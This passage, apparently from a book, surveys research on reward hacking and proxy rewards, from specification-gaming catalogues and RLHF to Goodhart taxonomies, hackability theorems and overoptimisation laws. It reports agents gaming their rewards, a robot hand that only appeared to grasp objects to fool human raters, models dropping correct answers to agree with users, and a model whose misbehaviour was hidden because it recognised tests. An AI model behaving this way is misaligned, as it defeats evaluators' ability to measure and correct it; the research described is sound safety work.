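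Jack Clark and Dario Amodei proposed three remedies: imitating human players, asking people to judge the program's performance, and inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games. They did not report testing any of these on the boat, and they warned that the third could go wrong. A program might learn from racing games that leaving the road brings only a small penalty, then apply that lesson where leaving the road is dangerous.

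A few months earlier, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had argued against treating such failures one at a time. They considered the view that the cases have little in common and that each bad reward simply reflects a designer's mistake, and thought it more fruitful to look for general causes. They listed six:

- The agent sees only part of what matters, so a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes.
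- Complicated systems have more bugs, and some of them will affect the reward.
- Rewards for abstract ideas need learned models, which clever inputs can fool.
- A measure may track the goal only until someone optimises it. For example, a robot rewarded for using cleaning supplies could pour bleach down the drain.
- Some rewards reinforce themselves. If a website shows popular advertisements in larger type, a brief burst of clicks can make one dominant for good.
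- The reward is computed somewhere in the physical world, where a capable agent could tamper with it.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) suggested ten defences against reward hacking, with caveats about several. Capping the reward prevents rare strategies with huge payoffs, but it doesn't stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing messes. Several different rewards may be harder to exploit than one, unless a single trick works on all of them. Training a reward model in advance and then freezing it keeps the agent from influencing it, but prevents anyone from improving it later. These were proposals for research, and the list did not indicate which cause of reward hacking would matter most in a new system.

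### A catalogue of failures

Researchers who evolve programs by simulated selection had been telling similar stories for years, and in 2018 Joel Lehman and dozens of colleagues published a collection of them. In one, a program evolved to land aircraft received a perfect score by creating forces so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and recorded them as zero. The same year Victoria Krakovna of the AI company DeepMind announced a public catalogue, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, that drew on this collection and others. Readers soon sent in new cases, and by 2020, when Krakovna and colleagues wrote about the catalogue for a wider audience, it held several dozen. It gives a description, authors and a source for each case but has no column for the cause or the fix.

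The table follows six of its cases further.

| Case | How the agent earned its score | Repair | Did the repair help elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | It approached the goal again and again | Charge for retreating what approaching pays | Yes, through the shaping theorem |
| Soccer robot | It touched the ball again and again | Pay for gaining the ball and charge for losing it | Yes, through the same theorem |
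| Boat race | It circled through three targets | Three proposals, with no reported test on the boat | Yes, human judgement of behaviour became a general method |
| Jumping creatures | They grew tall and stood still | Measure the height of the part that starts lowest | No, and it soon failed on the creatures too |
| Game inside a learned model | It moved so that the monsters never fired | Make the model's predictions more random | Partly, since robot researchers randomise simulators for a similar reason |
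| Robot hand | It only appeared to hold the object | Draw lines in the scene that show depth | No, it suited one camera view |

In the fourth case, a researcher evolved simulated creatures to jump and scored them by how high their centre of gravity rose. Some became tall towers. He then measured the height of whichever part had started nearest the ground, and the creatures evolved long poles for bodies and tipped over, which swung the foot into the air. Years later, DeepMind researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot turned the block upside down. The DeepMind researchers' mistake was almost the same as the earlier one, and the earlier repair had done nothing to prevent it.

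In the fifth case, a program learned to play a shooting game inside another program's learned model of the game. The model was wrong in places, and the player found movements that made fireballs disappear as they formed. Adding randomness to the model made such tricks unreliable, so the player had to learn skills that also worked in the real game. Engineers could use this fix on other learned models because those models also contain errors that a program can exploit.

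These six cases cannot show how often repairs carry over to other systems, because they are not a random sample. People submit failures to a catalogue because they are striking or funny. But the cases do suggest that repairs carried over when they came with an explanation of the failure that also applied to other systems, as the repairs to the bicycle and the learned model did. The lines around the robot hand came with no such explanation and fixed only one picture.

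### Learning the reward from comparisons

In 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind tried to avoid handwritten rewards altogether. Amodei, Christiano and Ray (2017), in *Learning from human preferences*, presented this as a step towards safe AI, since even a slightly wrong goal can lead to dangerous behaviour. The method is the origin of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which developers later applied to language models. Others had already trained small systems on human ratings and comparisons, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, reduced the amount of human feedback needed enough to make the approach practical for much larger ones.

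The method repeats three steps, which run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and an RL algorithm adjusts its policy to obtain more of the reward predicted by a *reward model*.
2. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. The reward model changes to fit the choices people have made so far.

The third step needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, the model assumes that a person prefers the first with probability

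e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)).

If two clips have equal total predicted rewards, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, and a clip whose total is 2 higher has an 88% chance. Chess ratings convert a difference in strength into a chance of winning in much the same way. Because people sometimes click the wrong clip, Christiano and colleagues also assumed that 10% of the answers were random.

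Agents trained with 700 human comparisons came close to ordinary RL on eight simulated robot tasks, although they never saw the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, were mixed. The agents did better than ordinary RL at the driving game Enduro, because people gave credit for any progress towards passing other cars, but failed to finish the first level of Qbert. The method also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which people could recognise but had no obvious way to write a reward for. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. Five thousand comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

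The experiments also tested a frozen reward model, the defence that Amodei and colleagues had suggested with reservations. In this test, a program that knew the true reward compared the clips in place of people. When it did so only at the start of training, the reward model captured just part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same volley endlessly. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns. Continued comparisons let people respond to what the agent does, which a frozen reward model, like a fixed throttle setting, does not allow.

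This loop can correct only the errors that people notice. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* also describes the robot hand from the table, which was supposed to grasp an object but moved between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to hold it. The new employee with the thermometer under the cold tap made a similar mistake, except that here the misleading instrument was a person's view. More comparisons from people watching the same video would have reinforced the mistake. The developers added thick lines to the scene so that people could judge depth, but people might miss something else in the next task.

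### Treating a written reward as evidence

Also in 2017, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed *inverse reward design*. The method keeps the handwritten reward but treats it as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes that designers write rewards that work well in the environments they have in mind. A candidate for the true reward is therefore more likely if an agent following the handwritten reward in the training environment would also score well on the candidate.

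Suppose a designer trains a delivery robot in a park, subtracting 1 point for each metre of path it crosses and 2 for each metre of grass. The park has no pond, so the designer sets no penalty for water. In a new park with a pond, a robot that followed the reward exactly as written would drive into the water, because it would lose no points for doing so.

With inverse reward design, the robot considers several possibilities, for example that a metre of water is worth −50, 0 or +50 points. The written reward would have worked equally well in the first park in all three cases, so it doesn't show which is right. If the three are equally likely, their average is zero, and a robot that maximised it would still drive into the pond. To avoid the pond, the robot has to plan cautiously, for instance by assuming the worst of the three. But it would then also avoid harmless unfamiliar things, such as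 a new footbridge.

The method protects against situations the designer didn't foresee, as long as the reward worked in the situations she did foresee. It would not have helped with the boat, whose reward already failed in the game it was trained on. A later review, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), credits the method with avoiding harmful side effects "to some degree".

### Coverage, prediction, design and limits

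The shaping theorem is the strongest result of the period. It covers a class of problems that Ng and colleagues stated in advance. Before training, a designer can add up the bonuses around a loop to predict whether an agent would gain reward by circling. The formula is a usable design rule, and the converse proves that no other kind of bonus carries the same guarantee. But the theorem concerns only bonuses and cannot be used to distinguish a good reward from a bad one, much as stability theory could not be used to choose the speed of a mill.

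Researchers studying inverse reinforcement learning showed that observing an expert in one environment is not enough to determine what she wants, and later work identified which additional observations are enough. These results clarify the limits of the method but are less useful for designing rewards, because they depend on knowing how people's behaviour reflects their wishes.

The catalogue does not state what class of cases it covers, and it proves no limits. *Concrete Problems* comes closer to a theory, and two later failures fit its warnings. The robot hand exploited an incomplete view, and the Pong agents exploited a frozen reward model. The Pong failure is better evidence because the warning it fits was about a particular method. However, the paper's six causes are so broad that they would fit most failures after the fact, and they gave nobody a way to predict which failure would occur.

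RLHF worked best as a design method. Developers could use the same procedure for backflips and driving games without writing a new reward for each. Its scope was less clear. It works where people can recognise good behaviour in a short clip, but nobody knew in advance where it would fail. The warning that an agent can be only as good as its evaluators' judgement was an observation that had been neither proved nor quantified.

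Randløv and Alstrøm wanted a program that could ride a bicycle to a goal, and their failure helped to produce a theorem, which supports the idea that practical repairs lead to understanding. The work on human comparisons also had a practical purpose, but it cited concerns about machines whose objectives differ from ours, so it is weaker evidence that ordinary product work would have led to the same result.

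None of this removed the need to check each new reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still describes reward hacking as a daily practical problem. One of its examples is a drone that earns its reward for radio coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low. The textbook recommends recording measures of the real task separately from the training reward. This works only if the designer has a measure that the reward left out.

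## Definitions, impossibility results and measured laws of proxy rewards, 2018 to 2026

By 2018 researchers had many examples of agents exploiting their rewards, but no definition that separated a safe proxy reward from an unsafe one. Over the next eight years they sorted the failures by mechanism, proved that almost no proxy is safe in a strict sense, and measured how far developers can optimise a learned reward before the results get worse.

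### Four ways for a measure to fail

The problem has a name from economics. In 1975 Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, argued that this one phrase covers at least four mechanisms:

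- In *regressional* failure, the measure equals the goal plus some noise, so anyone who picks the highest measurement also picks lucky noise.
- In *extremal* failure, optimisation leads to unusual conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its design allows.
- In *causal* failure, someone's intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A teacher who alters test scores raises the measure without any extra learning.
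- In *adversarial* failure, another agent with its own goals responds to the measure. In a story that may be legend, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

Regressional failure, the first kind, is the mildest. Suppose a coach rates players with a test, and that skill and test noise are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero with the same spread. Players who score 4 then have an average skill of 2, and those who score 6 have an average skill of 3. High scores overstate skill, but players with higher scores are still better on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says regressional failure seems the easiest kind to beat, because a statistician can correct for it. Extremal failure is harder to foresee because behaviour changes sharply as the system becomes more powerful.

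The four kinds often occur together, and the taxonomy doesn't provide a way to predict which one will affect a new reward. It did give later researchers terms to describe their measurements.

### What a reward leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied rewards that omit something people care about. Their example is a website that ranks posts. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the model limits the sum of the squares of the four quantities to 100. The reward includes only revenue and engagement, because the other two are hard to measure.

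Suppose the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a true value of 16. As the system shifts attention towards what it is rewarded for, it may reach 5 units of all four, which gives the highest possible true value, 20. Anyone who checked only at this point would conclude that the reward worked well. But the reward is only 10 and can still rise. At its maximum of 14.1, revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each, diversity and well-being are zero, and the true value is also 14.1, lower than at the start.

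The general theorem has two main conditions, which are roughly that a world pushed far enough in any direction must become impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted quantity must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete reward eventually brings the true value below any given level. This happens with every optimisation algorithm, because giving up some of an omitted quantity for slightly more reward always scores as an improvement. In the website example, no quantity can fall below zero, so the loss is limited.

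Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analysed two remedies. The first forbids the machine to change anything the reward doesn't mention. Any gain in reward is then a real gain, but the rule is hard to enforce when the set of unmentioned things is large and unknown. The second lets people revise the reward at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the machine could destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone reacted, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. If the machine wastes nothing, though, people can guarantee steady improvement by always rewarding the quantities that matter most at the moment.

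That guarantee holds only if the machine changes the world slowly relative to the time people take to react. Wiener made the same point in 1960 with his bottle factory, and here it is a condition in a proof.

### A strict definition of a safe proxy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if switching from some policy to another raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward. Otherwise they are *unhackable*, and raising the expected proxy reward never lowers the expected true reward.

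They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each room is truly worth 1. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, the proxy and true rewards are unhackable. If the proxy rewards only the attic, they are hackable, because the robot scores more by cleaning the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, which are together worth more. A proxy that ignores differences in value between rooms can also be unhackable or hackable. A proxy of 1 per room is unhackable when the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy is hackable, because the robot scores more for cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen alone.

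The robot in this example either cleans a room or doesn't. Most RL policies assign a probability to each action, and the requirement is far stricter for them. Suppose an agent has three possible actions with true rewards 0, 1 and 3, and the proxy gives them 0, 2 and 3. The proxy ranks the three actions correctly, but it misranks the second action against a policy that picks the first or third with equal probability. That policy earns 1.5 on average under both rewards, which is more than the second action's true reward of 1 but less than its proxy reward of 2.

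A different proxy value for the second action would not help unless it were exactly 1. If that value is x and the mixture chooses the third action with probability p, the mixture beats the second action under the true reward when p is above 1/3, and under the proxy when p is above x/3. Unless x is 1, some values of p lie between these thresholds, and for those values the two rewards rank the mixture and the second action differently.

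Skalse and colleagues proved in general that a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all available policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The proof assumes that the agent can use any policy that chooses actions with fixed probabilities in each situation. The result strengthens Wang and colleagues' definition of a faulty proxy, which covers only how a reward ranks individual answers. A checker that ranks every answer correctly can still misrank policies that produce different mixtures of answers.

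The theorem still applies when only good policies are considered. In the three-action example, a policy that takes the third action 90% of the time and the second 10% earns a true reward of 2.8 and a proxy reward of 2.9. A policy that takes the third action 94% of the time and the first 6% earns 2.82 on both. The two rewards still rank these policies differently, but choosing by the proxy now lowers the true reward by only 0.02.

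Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition may be too strict. In that example, an agent that fully maximises the proxy chooses the third action, which is also the best one. The definition also counts reversals that are very unlikely to matter in practice. For example, a dishwashing robot would earn a poor proxy score for solving climate change, but it is very unlikely to find that policy in training. Calling a reward hackable therefore means that an agent could exploit it, and the theorem doesn't give the probability that it will.

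### A correction and an extension in 2026

Skalse and colleagues also proved, more hopefully, that some interesting unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, found that this theorem needs one more condition. Suppose all the policies mix the same two actions in different proportions. Any reward then ranks them by the share of one action, ranks them in the reverse order, or values them all equally, so no proxy lies between perfect agreement and conflict. The added condition excludes such cases and leaves the broader conclusion intact.

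The paper's main result extends the impossibility theorem to learned models of the world, such as that of the player in the previous section that moved so that monsters never fired, which had the right reward but a faulty model of the game. Skalse's proof doesn't carry over, because a policy's value depends on the world model in a more complicated way than on the reward. The new proof uses small changes to a policy. If some change improves a policy under the real world and worsens it under the model, the original and changed policies are ranked in opposite orders. If no such change exists for any policy, the real world and the model rank all policies in the same order. The argument also gives Skalse's first theorem as a special case.

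The 2026 paper then asks a more practical question, how long a plan can be before the disagreements become large. Let δ be the model's greatest error in the probabilities of what happens next, and let ε be the largest disagreement the designer will accept, when each step pays between 0 and 1. Planning is safe up to an effective horizon of

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

steps. If δ is 1% and ε is 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. A model 100 times as accurate extends it only to 101 steps, because errors compound over the length of the plan. The bound is exact, so no better general guarantee exists for a designer who knows only δ and ε.

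### Sudden failures in more capable agents

These theorems show which failures are possible, but not how often real training leads to them. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty rewards for simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and an Atari game. They varied the agents' abilities, mainly by changing the size of their neural networks. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents earned less true reward, and in four of these the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size.

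In one traffic simulation, neural networks controlled cars joining a highway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge the cars, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp. This let the many cars on the highway drive faster, which raised the average speed even though the cars on the ramp were not moving.

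Factors other than network size also lowered the true reward. In the traffic simulation, it fell when an agent could adjust its speed more finely, and in the Atari game, it fell with longer training. In most cases the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated even after training, so the proxies were not obviously bad.

The count of five failures depends on which reward Pan and colleagues called the true one. In the insulin case, the larger network reduced the patient's medical risk further but used more insulin. This counted as a failure because they defined the true reward as the patient's expected cost, though many doctors would call it a success. The traffic result is a more convincing failure because hardly anyone would want cars to wait on a ramp indefinitely.

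Abrupt drops in true reward limit what developers can learn from smaller systems, because true reward might improve steadily with network size right up to the drop. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, but each detector they tested did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

### Measured laws for learned rewards

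In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI studied how true quality changes as training pushes a language model to score higher on a learned reward. Measuring this with people would have taken too many judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies.

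They optimised language models against the proxies in two ways. One was RL. The other was *best-of-n*, in which the model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To compare different amounts of optimisation, they used the *KL divergence* between the new policy and the original. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. If every answer it gives is now e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as before, the divergence is 1 nat. For best-of-n it is at most about

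KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

They took the square root of this quantity as the distance d. The true reward then followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
R = d(α − β log d) for RL,

where α and β depend on the reward model and on the method. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n gives the following results.

| Answers to choose from | KL (nats) | Distance d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
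| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

A developer with this reward model should stop at about 147 answers. With 24 million, the chosen answer would be no better than one taken at random, even though it would have the highest proxy score. The last row is an extrapolation, because the experiments stopped at 60,000 answers.

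Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. They also found that β shrinks smoothly as the reward model grows. Under the best-of-n formula, halving β doubles both the distance at which the true reward peaks and the height of the peak. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance.

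The taxonomy helps to explain the two coefficients. If the proxy's only fault were independent noise, as in the coach's test, the true reward would keep rising with the proxy. It falls instead, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to extremal failure. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better, which is true of ordinary answers but not of extremely long ones.

The RL formula also suggests how much fresh feedback helps. Suppose developers split the distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total true reward is higher than in a single round by βd log k. This agrees with the earlier finding by Christiano and colleagues that a frozen reward model captured only part of a game. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula over several rounds, and it must fail for very large k because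 the predicted gain grows without limit.

Unlike Pan and colleagues, Gao and colleagues found no sign that larger policies exploited a reward more. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best true reward at almost the same KL divergence. This is weak evidence because it covers only two sizes. Neither model could plan to deceive its grader, and Gao and colleagues warned that their laws may break down for models that can.

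### When a KL penalty fails

Developers often keep a policy close to its starting point by subtracting a penalty from the reward, in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from that starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping training early, though they thought this might depend on their settings. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that whether the penalty protects true reward depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors.

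The proxy score is the true value plus an error. Errors are *light-tailed* if extreme errors become rare at least exponentially fast, and *heavy-tailed* if they become rare more slowly. Suppose a policy behaves as before, except that in a fraction 10/t of cases it gives an answer whose error is greater than t. Its average proxy score then rises by about 10 or more, whatever t is. The table shows the new policy's KL divergence from the original when the original policy's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ and when it does so with probability e^(−t).

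| Size of error t | Share of answers changed | KL, heavy tail (1/t³) | KL, light tail (e^(−t)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With heavy-tailed errors, the policy can get its extra score for almost no penalty by exploiting a huge error once in 100,000 answers. The other answers don't change, so users don't benefit from the higher score. With light-tailed errors, the same gain always incurs a penalty of about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty enough can raise the best policy's true value to any desired level.

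They examined two open reward models, and the scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from its starting point and gain 0.026 points. The theorem for light-tailed errors doesn't strictly apply, because it assumes that errors are independent of true value, and in real reward models they probably aren't. The theorem for heavy-tailed errors shows only that a small KL divergence doesn't rule out harmful policies, not that training would find them. A simple precaution for developers is to cap the reward, which removes the danger of enormous scores.

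El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) reached a similar conclusion about tails in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which too much optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm, and prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which one holds. The obvious weakness in this line of work was the assumption of independence, which *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) aims to remove.

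### Proxies that correlate with the truth

Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan proposed a less strict definition of hackability than Skalse's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some reference policy, such as the model before RL. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

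In the three-action example, if the reference policy picks each action equally often, the proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.93. The policy that maximises the proxy earns 3, while the reference policy averages 1.33. The proxy is therefore safe by the new definition, although it is hackable by Skalse's.

Correlation alone is not enough, as Pan's traffic experiments suggest. An answer that the reference policy almost never gives has almost no effect on the correlation, however badly the proxy misjudges it. The policy therefore also has to stay close to the reference, and a short calculation shows in what sense. Scale both rewards so that under the reference policy they have mean 0 and variance 1, and let ρ be their correlation. Then for any other policy

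true reward ≥ ρ × proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²)χ²),

where χ², the *chi-squared divergence*, is the reference policy's average of (p/q − 1)², and p/q is how many times as likely the new policy has made an outcome. If ρ is 0.9 and the proxy reward is 2, the true reward is at least 0.49 when χ² is 9. When χ² is above about 17, the formula no longer guarantees any improvement.

χ² divergence penalizes rare extremes much more than KL divergence does. In the last row of the heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence is 0.0003 nats, but χ² is about 100 million.

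The penalty's effect also depends on what it compares. According to Kwa and colleagues, Laidlaw and his co-authors showed that a KL penalty on actions can be ineffective, and proposed comparing how often each policy visits each state instead. A driver who turns the wheel at one wrong moment takes almost the same actions as a safe driver but ends up in a ditch, a state the safe driver never visits. Kwa and colleagues add that a KL penalty on states still has the same weakness with rare, extreme rewards.

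*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses the new definition to prove that, under the paper's assumptions, the best policy for the repaired reward scores at least as high on the true reward as the reference policy does. This guarantees little if the reference policy is poor.

### Do developers use these results?

The KL penalty is the clearest link between this theory and practice. Wang and colleagues include it in their statement of the standard RLHF objective. Researchers were already using it as a useful fix before anyone had proved when it works. Later theory described some of its limits, and Kwa and colleagues concluded that it cannot by itself explain why RLHF has succeeded so far.

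The penalty does help. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with and without it. On one of them, the penalty cut the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers to agree with users from 67.6% to 53.8%. The rate was 34.1% before RL, so the penalty prevented less than half of the increase, and a helpfulness score fell by 9 points. A method that trained one model to find exploits and another to recognise them reduced the rate to 36.4% with almost no loss of helpfulness. That method searches for exploits in a particular reward model and needs no theorem about tails or correlations.

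It is harder to tell whether companies use the overoptimisation laws to decide when to stop training. Companies have an obvious use for the laws, and Gao and colleagues worked at OpenAI with the training set-up of InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model. Like Nyquist at AT&T, they studied the failures of their own company's method. But they also hoped to help prevent dangerous misalignment in future systems, so they were not working only to improve a product. Developers can do less with Skalse's theorem. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to produce a policy and then checking that policy before release, which a careful developer would do anyway.

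### Is this a general theory?

Skalse's theorem does best on coverage because it applies to every environment with finitely many states and actions, a class specified in advance. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give exact conditions, but these would be difficult to check for a real website. Gao and colleagues established their laws for one family of language models with an artificial source of truth, and saw visually similar results in one other setting. Wang and colleagues claim the widest coverage for their Proxy Compression Hypothesis, which attributes reward hacking to compressing many human values into a simple score, optimising that score hard, and letting the policy and its grader adapt to each other. Nearly any failure fits this description, so the hypothesis is hard to test.

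The best-of-n law is the strongest predictive result in the RL record up to this point, because the formula came before the data that confirmed it. It predicts how much quality will fall, but not what the bad answers will look like. The abrupt changes Pan reported suggest that such a curve may not continue smoothly in a more capable system.

The laws also let a developer estimate how large a reward model to train and how far to optimise against it, which the earlier catalogue of failures did not. But to find α and β, she has to measure true quality independently of the reward model, and their values may change with the next model. The mathematical results suggest cruder rules, such as limiting the reward and revising it often.

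The theorems are most impressive as limits, but Bode's sensitivity integral is still more useful to an engineer than Skalse's theorem. Stein, for example, could use the integral to quantify the X-29's problem. Under Skalse's theorem, almost every proxy fails equally, even one that gives its highest score to the best action. The safe horizon of 2026 and the correlation bound are closer to Bode's result because they measure the harm. But engineers can rarely obtain the number each requires, which is the largest error in a model of the world for the safe horizon and the proxy's correlation with what people really want for the correlation bound.

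## The argument over whether practice leads to theory, 2017 to 2026

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google complained in a prize speech at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, that machine learning had become alchemy. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* reports that he credited alchemists with real discoveries, including medicines and ways of making glass, and machine-learning researchers with programs that recognise voices and win at Go. But the researchers often couldn't explain why their methods worked, and Rahimi wanted systems that affect health care and elections to rest on rigorous knowledge.

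In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that engineering artifacts have "almost always preceded the theoretical understanding" of them. He thought that theorists left to themselves study simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance. He added that insisting on theory had already done harm. For more than ten years, researchers neglected neural networks, which worked but had no proof that training would converge, in favour of methods that had such proofs.

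Rahimi then narrowed his complaint in *Response to Yann LeCun*, where he described the problem as one of teaching and asked for simple experiments and simple theorems. According to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, he and several colleagues later proposed that researchers delete the parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works. LeCun agreed about the teaching but doubted that simple theorems about neural networks exist. He compared the problem to the motion of three bodies under gravity, which has no general formula. But a system can still be partly understood without a general solution. Maxwell found out when small disturbances in a governor die away, even though Airy couldn't solve his own governor equation.

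### Checking LeCun's examples

LeCun supported his claim with a list of inventions that came before the theory of them.

| LeCun's example | Practice | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine and thermodynamics | Savery's steam pump, 1698 | Carnot's limit on heat engines, 1824 |
| Telescope and optics | Dutch telescopes, 1608 | Kepler's explanation of them, 1611 |
| Airplane and aerodynamics | The Wrights' flight, 1903 | Bryan's stability analysis, 1911 |
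| Radio and information theory | Marconi's radio telegraph, 1890s | Shannon's information theory, 1948 |
| Computer and computer science | Electronic computers, 1940s | Turing's universal machine, 1936 |

The steam engine is a good example of practice leading to theory, and Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* treats it as perhaps the best. The engine also shows what engineers gained from the theory. In its modern form, Carnot's limit on the share of heat that an engine can turn into work is 1 − T₁/T₂, where T₂ is the absolute temperature of the boiler and T₁ that of the condenser. With a boiler at 100°C and a condenser at 40°C, the limit is about 16%, however well the engine is built.

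The telescope and the airplane are weaker examples of practice leading to theory. Kepler had published a book on optics in 1604, so he already had most of the theory he applied to the telescope. Mathematicians had written down the equations of fluid motion decades before the Wrights flew, though nobody could use them to design a wing.

Radio supports LeCun only because he paired it with information theory. Maxwell predicted electromagnetic waves in the 1860s, and Heinrich Hertz produced them in a laboratory in the late 1880s, before anyone built a radio, so that theory did not come from fixing radios. The computer is a clear counterexample. Before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer, Alan Turing described a machine that could run any program and proved that there are questions no program can answer. Quanta Magazine adds the example of Einstein's general relativity, without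 which satellite navigation would drift by about 7 miles a day.

Another weakness of the list is that it includes only inventions that eventually got a theory. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a blog post by a cryptography teacher, compares cryptography before Claude Shannon and public-key encryption to alchemy. By then, people had invented, broken and replaced ciphers for centuries without arriving at an account of what makes a cipher secure. So LeCun is right that practice often comes before theory, but his examples don't show that practice is enough to produce a theory, or how long that should take.

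### The case for starting with today's failures

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies how neural networks work internally, adopted a practice-first view after disappointing results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from late 2025, explains why the team gave up its ambition to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team had spent much of 2024 on *sparse autoencoders*, which split a network's internal activity into components that people can interpret. It measured progress by how accurately the components reproduced the original activity, but learned little from improving this number. It learned more from testing whether classifiers built from these components would cope better with unfamiliar data. The team had expected that they would, but they mostly did not.

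The team now recommends picking a goal that matters for future systems, finding a task on a current model that tracks it, and trying the simplest methods first. Its main example is an audit of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model, but they were able to use one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its internal activity associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8%.

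The example doesn't quite support the recommendation, though. The audit work began with someone wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Jack Lindsey, whose team did the work, finds set tasks useful for checking a result but not for guiding the research. A reader of the essay similarly objected that Newton and Darwin could never have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Google DeepMind's team concedes that this might be true and that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

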